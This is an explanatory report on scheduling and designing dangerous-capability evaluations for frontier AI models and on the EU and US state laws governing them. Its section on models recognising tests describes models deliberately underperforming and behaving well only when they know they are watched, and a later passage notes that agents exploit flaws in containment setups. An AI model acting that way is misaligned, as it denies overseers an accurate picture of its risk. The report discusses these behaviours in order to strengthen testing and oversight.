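The model has no variable for the interval between tests, but its assumptions allow a rough estimate of the interval's effect. Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an unchanged test gives the same result, so new information comes only from tests at levels the AI system has newly reached. More frequent testing therefore shortens the wait until someone runs a test that would detect the danger, but does not make any test more sensitive. If evaluators test each time the danger rises by D units, this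 wait averages D/2. On a scale with no upper limit, the average delay after a crossing is then about 1/k + D/2.

With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a test every 2 units, the delay is 3 units. Halving the interval reduces the delay to 2.5 units, while raising the sensitivity to 2 reduces it to 1.5. So a developer with weak tests gains more by improving them than by running them twice as often.

By the same formula, a buffer that looks large enough can fail because the tests are poor. Suppose the developer sets its alert threshold two units below the real danger and tests continuously. By the time the AI system reaches the real danger, tests with a sensitivity of 2 have missed the alert threshold only 2% of the time, compared with 37% for tests with a sensitivity of 0.5.

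Bova and colleagues saw a risk in testing rarely. Evaluators who observe only a few large jumps in capability learn little about how danger grows as capability increases, and if their estimates are already too low, a system can pass the threshold in the next jump without their noticing. They also advised against spending the whole testing budget on either today's abilities or the distant threshold. Evaluators who focus only on present abilities fall further behind as models improve, and those who focus only on the threshold may not notice that models are approaching it.

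The researchers acknowledged that their assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice, because real tests can raise false alarms and an AI model may deliberately underperform. They also found it hard to infer a sensitivity from published evaluations by either Apollo Research or METR. Their model is therefore useful for comparing plans, but a company cannot use it to determine whether 2x or 4x is safe.

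### Abilities that appear within one interval

Testing at fixed increases in compute works only if the model changes gradually enough for a test to detect the change while the model is still within the buffer. A dangerous ability can appear faster than that, even when the underlying skills improve steadily. For example, if a computer attack requires ten steps in a row, a model that completes each step 70% of the time succeeds at the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%. If the model goes from 70% to 95% between two tests, it can look harmless in one test and already be seriously dangerous by the next.

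A shorter interval lowers the chance of such a surprise but can't remove it, since the change might take less than a doubling of compute. Measuring the individual steps of a task helps more. Bova and colleagues describe how METR tested OpenAI's o1 model on difficult machine-learning research tasks and gave it credit for each part it completed, so its score could rise before it finished any task. Partial scores give less warning if success depends on one crucial insight.

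Forecasts are also unreliable when change is sudden. Bova and colleagues warned that evaluators who rely heavily on past trends may recognize a turning point late, even if their earlier estimates were good. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi raised a similar concern about OpenAI's plan to learn from each successive release. He thought the company might fail to anticipate discontinuous changes, which he considered the most dangerous situations. This objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's schedule than to Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI had the shortest interval but relied on forecasts, while the other two had a numerical buffer.

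### Gains that compute does not count

A model can also become more dangerous without any increase in its measured effective compute. Web access and longer reasoning can have this effect without changing its weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but a metric based on how well the model predicts text may not reflect what the model learned.

Anthropic's first policy dealt with part of this problem. It counted a model as level 3 if later improvements could give it the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the cost of training it. Testers therefore had to use the best prompting, tools and fine-tuning they knew of. The three-month interval was meant to account for techniques invented after the tests.

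A model can also exceed the 6x buffer before a test is due under either interval. Suppose its effective compute grows by almost 4x in a little under three months. If better tools and prompting over the same period are worth another doubling, the model has in effect grown almost 8x. Google DeepMind's buffer had the same weakness, because it covered 6x in compute or three months of fine-tuning, and a model could make both gains at once.

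This problem has become more serious since the companies wrote their schedules because of the shift toward later training and longer reasoning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described. Rules based on compute remain useful for large pretraining runs, but they cover a shrinking share of the ways models improve.

### Anthropic's account of its first year

*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic published on October 15, 2024, describes how the company had followed its own schedule. In its first compliance review, Anthropic found that it had not met the policy's exact requirements in a few cases. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The policy had also been unclear about how and where to record changes to the first edition's placeholder tests. In some evaluations, testers might have obtained slightly better results with standard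 techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests, that the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

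The delay was small. Even if effective compute grew 15 times a year, it would grow only about 2% in three days. The weak elicitation matters more because it could lower the score on every test, even those run on time. Anthropic's announcement called the missing performance slight but gave no figure, and readers had to rely on the company's own assessment of how far its models were from danger.

The revised policy, which took effect the same day, kept the 4x compute interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic would now run a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it still had no metric for the effect of these improvements. Testing and the resulting decision would ideally take no more than about a month.

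Anthropic measured the 4x increase from the last model that had undergone a full assessment. This prevents a company from avoiding a test by making many small upgrades, since four successive increases of 1.5x multiply to about 5x. The assessment no longer used a fixed 6x buffer. Testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, and they had to informally forecast how its scores would change before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than another 4x increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

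A written argument of this kind can include evidence that a single multiple leaves out, but outsiders can check a multiple more easily. The longer calendar interval is harder to defend because it doubled the time allowed for improvements that Anthropic admitted it could not measure, and left the same executive to decide whether to order an earlier assessment.

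## What a test plan contains, as worked out in 2024 and 2025

Besides scheduling tests, a developer has to choose them and decide how to respond to each score. Three documents cover those choices in detail. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blank policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers.

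METR wrote commitments that a company could adopt after filling in the blanks, while the Frontier Model Forum mostly described what developers do or may choose to do. NIST's draft covers only deliberate misuse, so it offers little guidance on a model that causes harm on its own.

The companies' own frameworks were less complete. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025 and found that nine defined capability thresholds, nine stated when the company would test, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during tests, fewer than for any other element compared.

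The invented company that feared attacks on computer networks could write its plan entry like this:

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | A criminal gang without skilled hackers uses the model to shut down a hospital network for ransom |
| Capability threshold | The model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help |
| Tasks | 100 practice tasks on copies of real systems; a model at the threshold would solve about 70 |
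| Alert threshold | 50 tasks, each solved at least once in 30 attempts |
| Elicitation | A version that does not refuse, the best available tools, and two weeks of work on prompts |
| Checkpoints | At the old model's effective compute, at each doubling, every two weeks during RL runs, and before internal use |
| Testers | A team outside the training group; a security firm repeats ten of the tasks |
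| Decision | Below 50, training continues; at 50 or more, training stops and outside specialists begin a two-week study |
| Test environment | No internet access, a new machine for each attempt, and a person on duty who can shut it down |
| Records | All prompts, settings and transcripts; a public summary within two weeks of release |
| Revision | Every six months, or when any model solves 90 tasks |

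### From a harm scenario to a threshold

NIST calls the harm scenario a threat profile. The profile describes the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. NIST recommended writing these profiles before training, using evidence about how people have used and misused similar models. One ability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a national intelligence service would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

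The right test depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. For biological and chemical weapons, NIST suggested considering a lone actor with little expertise, a trained scientist, and an organized group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory. To learn whether a model helps the lone actor, testers can give the model to novices. They would learn little from that experiment about whether it helps the scientist, who already knows most of what the novices would learn.

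A developer also has to decide what to compare the model with. NIST counted only the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI instead measured help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. The gap between the two approaches grows as new models are released. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, comparing each model with the previous one shows a gain of only two points, while comparing the fifth with a fixed baseline shows all ten. A fixed baseline also counts some help that attackers could already get from a rival's model, but it reveals a large change that accumulates in small steps.

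METR left the exact wording of its capability thresholds blank but attached requirements to them. A developer would need security against most cybercrime groups and insiders before it built a model that could help a nonexpert make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that could automate AI research would need protection against national cyber forces' top-priority operations. The Frontier Model Forum gave no detailed guidance on how much ability is too much and left that to future work.

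### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Testers cannot ask a model to help release a real pathogen, so they need substitutes. NIST sorted the possible tasks by their relation to the actual misuse:

- A close match is nearly the real thing, such as an authorized attempt to break into a working computer system.
- A safe proxy requires the same abilities without the danger, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a weapon's.
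- A subtask is one difficult step in the chain.
- A task with similar demands draws on related skills, as ordinary laboratory work does.
- A simpler task is one that experts are confident is much easier than the misuse.

If a model cannot complete a necessary step of an attack, or a much easier task, it probably cannot carry out the whole attack. Success at that step or task is much weaker evidence that it can, because it may still fail at other steps. METR based its evaluation process on this asymmetry. Testers look for tasks that the dangerous ability requires and that the model "robustly" cannot do, meaning that it still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed. They then report which abilities these failures rule out.

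The Frontier Model Forum used a similar method, called a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify the obstacle that currently stops most attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model helps overcome it. The experts may choose the wrong obstacle. For example, a model that is bad at inventing new biological threats might still help someone produce a known one. An attacker could also combine two models, using one for ideas and another for practical details, even if neither would help enough alone. A plan can reduce these problems by covering several obstacles and letting the tested model use other widely available models.

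A high score can also exaggerate the danger. NIST warned that a cheap benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that a more realistic test does not confirm. The model may have seen the questions during training, or it may know facts about a procedure that a novice still could not carry out. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that even a realistic laboratory study can overstate the risk, because the organizers provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which real attackers have to supply themselves.

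To reflect this uncertainty, METR asked developers to publish two scores for each threshold. If a model scores below the lower one, the developer is confident that the model has not reached the threshold. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. In the invented plan, these scores are 50 and 70 tasks. If the model scores 60, the developer can't tell whether it has reached the threshold and needs better evidence before continuing.

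### Cheap tests often, expert studies when needed

Expert studies are too slow and expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, so NIST recommended starting with automated or other inexpensive tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to more precise and expensive tests.

The Frontier Model Forum gave rough estimates of how long this work takes. A developer can compare a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks within days. A bottleneck assessment near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results need more study. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack, for example by giving novices a series of laboratory tasks with and without the model. The Forum considered these the most realistic tests available, but so expensive that a developer might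 run them periodically on a representative model instead of on every new one.

METR adapted the method for smaller developers. These companies would rely on public benchmarks as long as their models scored below the leading models of early 2024, scored well below both human experts and those leading models on tests related to dangerous abilities, and had no special training on chemical or biological data. If a model failed to meet any of these conditions, the company would begin the full evaluation process. Among the policies that METR compared, the one from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had a similar rule. G42 presumed that its model was below a threshold if it scored lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that was definitely below that threshold.

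The cheap tests limit what the system can catch, because the experts study only the models those tests flag. Suppose the cheap tests miss 20% of dangerous models and the experts miss 10% of the dangerous models they study. Together they miss 20% + (80% × 10%), or 28%. Halving the experts' miss rate reduces this to 24%, while halving the cheap tests' miss rate reduces it to 19%.

A developer should therefore set the alert threshold low and accept some false alarms, although each one may delay training by two weeks. It can also schedule occasional expert studies even when there has been no alarm. The Frontier Model Forum noted that developers may run such studies at various stages to check their assumptions about what stops attackers.

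Expert studies can fail too, particularly when they are small. Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task using ordinary internet sources and 40% complete it with the model's help. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the constants give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives about 78 people per group, or nearly 160 in all. With 20 people per group, the study would detect this doubling only about 30% of the time, so finding no significant effect would be weak evidence of safety.

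### How many attempts to give the model

AI models give different answers to the same question, so a single attempt at a task may fail even though the model can do it. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance that 30 attempts all fail | Attempts needed to keep this chance below 5% |
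|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 299 |

To choose the number of attempts, the developer first decides how low a success rate would still be dangerous, which depends on the harm scenario. A gang that can attack hundreds of companies may profit from a 1% success rate, while someone who will be caught after one failed attempt needs a much higher rate. The invented company decides that 10% matters and accepts a 5% chance of seeing no successes on a task where the model's true rate is 10%. That requires 29 attempts per task, which it rounds up to 30. With 100 tasks, each checkpoint needs 3,000 attempts. At $5 per attempt, this costs $15,000, far less than a frontier training run.

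More attempts also produce more lucky successes. A model with a success rate of only 1% will solve a task at least once in 30 attempts about 26% of the time. One success should therefore count toward the alert threshold but should not be treated as proof that the model is dangerous. Testers can also record the success rate on each task so that the specialists know which results were flukes.

The number of attempts must stay the same from one model to the next. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task will solve it at least once 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 79% of the time with 30. A company that changed from 30 attempts to 10 could lower its model's score without making the model safer. The old model's score of 30 tasks is a fair comparison only if that model also had 30 attempts at each task.

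By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's 2023 warning level was cautious. A model would reach it by completing half the tasks, with ten attempts at each. If all the tasks were equally difficult, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would be enough on average.

Extra attempts do not show whether the 100 tasks represent the others an attacker might face. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, a model that solves 50 of them could plausibly solve 40% to 60% of the wider set. Only more tasks would narrow that range much. In work published by NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) showed how a statistical model can separate the sources of variation in a benchmark score and estimate each question's difficulty. A developer can use these results to decide whether to add attempts or tasks.

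### Bringing out the model's full ability

The calculation of how many attempts are needed assumes that the testers use the model well. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time with good prompts and tools but only 1% of the time with the testers' first setup. Testers who make 30 attempts with that setup will miss the ability 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they would need 299 attempts with the first setup but only 29 with the better one. A poor score from a poor setup therefore does not prove that a model is safe.

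METR said testers should make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the model's weights and code might make. This could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks, having several copies work together, and connecting the model to the most helpful tools. The Frontier Model Forum instead matched the effort to the attacker in the harm scenario. An unskilled attacker might use only well-known tricks to get around refusals, while a sophisticated one might remove the safety training altogether.

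The Forum's approach avoids treating a model as dangerous because of an ability that no likely attacker could bring out. But it relies on a correct guess about who will attack, and one theft of the weights could give the model to a much more capable group. METR's standard is safer while the developer's security is weak. Under either approach, testers may have less time and money than an attacker, and NIST advised them to allow for this gap when they interpret the score.

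The companies also disagreed about how far testing should go. According to METR, Anthropic assumed that attackers might bypass refusals or steal the weights, and tested models without the safety training that could hide an ability. Meta said it might take an attacker's costs and access to restricted materials into account. Google DeepMind sought to give its models "appropriate" tools, a word that leaves testers much discretion.

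The late discovery of GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning and the weak elicitation in some of Anthropic's early tests support the stricter approach. Published scores can also reflect weak elicitation. For a benchmark on biological laboratory procedures, METR listed average scores of 38.4% for experts and 33% for OpenAI's o1. The o1 version tested had safety measures and was given one attempt per question. A version without refusals might have done better, so the gap of about five points was not a reliable safety margin.

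Developers can build versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently supplied it with such versions. A test plan can require the developer to prepare one before the first checkpoint is due.

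The plan can also specify when the testers may stop trying to improve the score. METR asked developers to measure how results change as they put more effort into elicitation. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks after one week of work on prompts and tools, 46 after two weeks and 49 after four. Each doubling of effort adds half as many tasks as the previous one. If this continues, the score will level off at about 52, above the alert threshold of 50. The testers should then either raise the alarm at 49 or keep working on elicitation.

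The Frontier Model Forum suggested leaving a margin or giving each result an expiration date, to allow for better prompts and tools that users invent later. METR set a limit of six months between full evaluations.

### When the model recognizes a test

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum thought that models did not yet pose a significant risk of deliberately underperforming on their own initiative. Some could manipulate test results in basic ways, but only when explicitly told to. The Forum expected that later models might recognize tests and behave deceptively. By 2026, test recognition was already a practical problem for behavior tests, as Apollo Research's experience with Claude 4.6 showed.

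A model that recognizes tests can make forbidden behavior look rarer than it is. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 10% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, the testers will see the forbidden act in only 2% of their attempts. Thirty attempts will then miss the act 55% of the time, compared with 4% if the model recognized no tests, and the testers will need 149 attempts to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. If the model recognizes every test, the testers will never see the act, however many attempts they make.

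Testers can search the transcripts for attempts in which the model mentioned a test and report those results separately. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without obvious clues, such as the tool names that affected the results in *PropensityBench*. A large difference between the two versions would mean that the results with obvious clues are too optimistic.

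For capability tests, the Frontier Model Forum described early countermeasures such as comparing a model's answers with one another and examining its reasoning. It also advised developers to investigate unexpectedly low scores. If the invented company forecast that its new model would solve 45 tasks and it solves only 28, fewer than the old model, the test may be faulty or the model may be holding back. The plan should treat this as a failed measurement and require a new test before training continues, because otherwise the company could proceed fastest after the most suspicious result.

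### Choosing checkpoints and testers

NIST recommended testing during training, after training, and when the model becomes part of a larger product. The Frontier Model Forum suggested tracking how well the model predicts scientific or technical text during pretraining, when benchmarks may not be very informative. If the model improves much faster on biology papers than earlier models did, developers can run the proper tests earlier than planned.

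According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release. A developer can therefore test for it later than for autonomy, deception or abilities that a sophisticated thief would want.

Developers would ideally test the exact version they plan to release, but this leaves little time before launch. Some were experimenting with testing a slightly earlier checkpoint and then using automated measures to confirm that the model had not changed much. The Forum did not yet consider this reliable. A developer that uses this approach should assume that the final model is more capable than the one it tested.

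Most frontier developers have separate teams for testing and building models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also separate the testers from the people who make the final decision, which protects the testers from pressure to meet a launch date. NIST recommended choosing testers who are independent of the developer to try to break a model's safeguards, and rewarding them for success. Without a reward, testers have little reason to keep trying after their first attempts fail.

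### Who has to prove what

METR's template limits the company's discretion the most. Before increasing the training of a leading model, the company would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated activity. The safety case would have to show that the next increase would not take the model past a threshold before the necessary safeguards were ready, and an outside organization would have to approve it. If the company could not confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security was adequate, it would halt frontier development.

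Under the invented company's plan, training continues unless the model solves 50 tasks. If the test software breaks and produces no score, nothing in that plan stops the run. Under METR's rule, the run could not go beyond the approved limit, because the company would lack the evidence it needed. METR's rule is safer for that reason, but it requires a qualified outside organization that can respond quickly. Thousands of expensive chips may stand idle while the developer waits for approval.

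In the frameworks METR compared, the final decision generally stayed inside the company. At OpenAI it belonged to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose, and at Cohere, a Canadian developer, to the chief scientist. The Frontier Model Forum wanted one clearly accountable decision-maker with the authority to stop training or a release. It also allowed some limited releases, for example to trusted partners, while testing continued, provided that early results showed minimal risk. NIST asked developers to write down concrete steps to take if their planned safeguards proved inadequate, and said that delaying a model's development might be appropriate.

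### Containing the test

A realistic test of a dangerous ability needs strong containment. The Frontier Model Forum recommended isolated test environments with strict limits on outside access, and harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. These precautions can make a test less realistic. A model without internet access may fail at a task it could complete with a web search, so testers may need to give it a stored copy of the relevant web pages.

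Agents require more detailed rules because they can take many actions without supervision. The NAAIMES (2026) best-practice document on evaluations excludes agent tests, partly because setting up the isolated environment raises additional problems. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies recommended giving an agent only the access it needs, using each test machine once, and sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also advised developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Under a plan written on that assumption, the testers try to break out of the environment themselves before they put a model in it.

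### Records and revisions

NIST wanted developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts, the settings and the scoring method. It also wanted them to keep a sample of the test data, explain how the tasks relate to the harm scenario and, where possible, compare earlier risk assessments with what happened after similar models came into use. This comparison is especially useful because it shows whether a company's forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

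METR proposes that the developer publish its capability report, with sensitive details removed, within two weeks after it has both approved the report and put the model on sale. Because of the sales condition, a company could use a powerful model internally for a year without having to publish the report. The invented company's plan has the same flaw, since it promises a public summary only after release. The company could fix this by counting the two weeks from the model's first internal use.

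In preregistration, testers record their questions, methods and scoring rules before they begin. The Frontier Model Forum thought this might sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in a new evaluation only while running it. But they can correct a flaw without hiding the original result. If ten of an evaluation's 100 tasks turn out to be impossible, the testers can report the score both with and without them and explain the difference.

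Changes to the plan itself need a similar procedure. METR required a named committee to approve each update at least two weeks before it took effect. It also required the company to publish the new version with a list of changes and links to the old ones. NIST advised adding harm scenarios as research reveals new kinds of misuse. When the invented company replaces its 100 tasks with harder ones, it should also give the new tasks to the old model. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a harder test.

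## Legal duties and when they begin, 2025 and 2026

The guidance from METR, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary. The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write down how they assess severe risks, but none requires a regulator to approve the plan before training. The laws differ in when each duty begins and in how much the company may decide for itself.

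### Notice to the European Commission

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. It sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models that could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

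The developer must notify the European Commission, which enforces these rules. Article 52 of the act sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies reserve chips for a large training run long before it begins, so they can usually predict whether it will exceed 10^25 operations. The deadline can therefore fall before training ends, or even before it starts.

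On July 10, 2025, the Commission released a code of practice that spells out the act's other duties. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. A developer can prove compliance by other methods, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and signing the code is not conclusive proof.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

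Suppose a company that has never trained such a model decides the size of a 100-day training run 30 days before it starts. The company must notify the Commission at least 16 days before training begins. If it waits until then, its framework is due on day 12 of the run, so it could begin training before the framework is finished. For its next model, it would already have a framework and would have to keep it up to date.

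The company gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. A framework is confirmed once it has passed the company's own approval procedure. The office does not have to approve the framework.

### Tests and decisions during a European run

According to Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins when its large pretraining run starts and includes all later training of that model by the same developer. Signatories must assess the model's risks continuously during this lifecycle, so the duty to test applies from the first day of the run.

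The code lets each company choose its own "trigger points" for short, often automated evaluations, with no set interval between tests. The company explains and justifies these points in its framework. It may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power a model uses while answering, or the tools it can reach. Such triggers can catch many of the capability gains that a schedule based only on pretraining compute would miss. The code requires only that the trigger points be appropriate, so the invented company's schedule would easily comply, and a much sparser one might too.

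The code also requires capability thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. For each tier, the framework describes the safeguards the company would need. It also gives the company's estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and officials can later compare it with what happened.

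A signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That judgment must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that someone might get around. If the signatory can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to a duty to pause training.

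The company makes this judgment itself. It gives the AI Office its written reasons in a model report, due when the model goes on the market. Unless officials ask earlier, they may not learn why a company continued a worrying run until months after the decision. If a company keeps a model purely for internal research, the report may never fall due.

### Model reports and yearly reviews

Before release, signatories carry out a full assessment. They identify and analyze the risks, then decide whether those risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The model report gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

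The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use these samples to check whether a model scored low because, for example, it refused the task or a tool broke. Independent outside evaluators normally take part in the testing, and a company that used none must justify this.

A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the test results.

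After release, the company must update the report if something seriously weakens the reasons given in it. Further training, new tools, longer reasoning or a serious incident could do this. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. Samwald and colleagues allow three exceptions: the model has not changed, a more capable one will go on the market within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one the company has already assessed.

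The framework must have its own review every 12 months, starting from the model's release, or sooner if an incident or a new way of developing models casts doubt on it. Reviewers examine whether the framework is adequate for the coming year and whether the company followed it. They must record every lapse and the reason for it, much as Anthropic did voluntarily in 2024.

The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. Of these powers, access matters most for testing, because officials no longer have to rely entirely on the company's scores. A recall cannot prevent a danger that arises during training.

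### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that intends to exceed this figure is covered from the first day of the training run.

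The most important duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without publishing a framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model at release.

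A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It also covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, the company must review its assessments and safeguards.

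Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require a protocol for a particular model before its training starts. An established developer will already have a framework when it begins its next run, but a company training its first frontier model becomes subject to the duty to have one only once training has started. The law also leaves the test intervals and the threshold for stopping entirely to the company.

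The duty to comply makes a developer's written commitments legally binding. A developer that commits to testing at every doubling of effective compute and then skips a test breaks the law. This also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "when appropriate" than a promise to test on a specific date.

Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any important change, with their reasons for it, within 30 days. The invented company could therefore raise its alert threshold the day after a model exceeded it and wait a month to explain why. Outsiders would at least learn of the change, and the company could not lawfully make a materially false statement about it.

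Before or at release, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office of another reasonable schedule. They can alert officials to a dangerous model before its release if the developer has assessed it.

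### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, moved its start date to January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Much of the final text comes from California's law. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that lawmakers dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors.

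The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's statute (10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue), the same yearly review and the same 30-day deadline for publishing changes. But it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, a phrase California's statute lacks. That wording could make a vague framework easier to challenge, though no court has yet interpreted it. New York's Department of Financial Services can also issue regulations under the act, which may settle how much detail is enough.

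New York comes closer than the other regimes to requiring a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. A company that already qualifies as a large developer must have the statement on file before its next training run begins. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not a test plan, an expected capability or a reason to believe the run is safe. The company renews it every two years, or earlier if the information changes.

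The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework. For a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, the fine may cost less than a long delay, so much of the deterrent would have to come from publicity.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it does not require large developers to have a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law requires yearly updates to the framework and a public report before each release, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large developers must also send regular summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency management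 agency.

Illinois added the outside audit that New York had dropped. An independent third party must check each year whether a large developer has complied, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum fines match New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the later start gives companies time to fit these audits into their existing compliance work.

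This kind of audit can reveal that a company skipped a test or changed a record. But a company that sets a threshold far too high may still pass if it follows its framework. The audit is also yearly, while a training run may last only a few months, so an auditor could arrive after the model has been in use for half a year.

### How soon the authorities must hear about an incident

Signatories of the European code report on a scale that depends on the harm. Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

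- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

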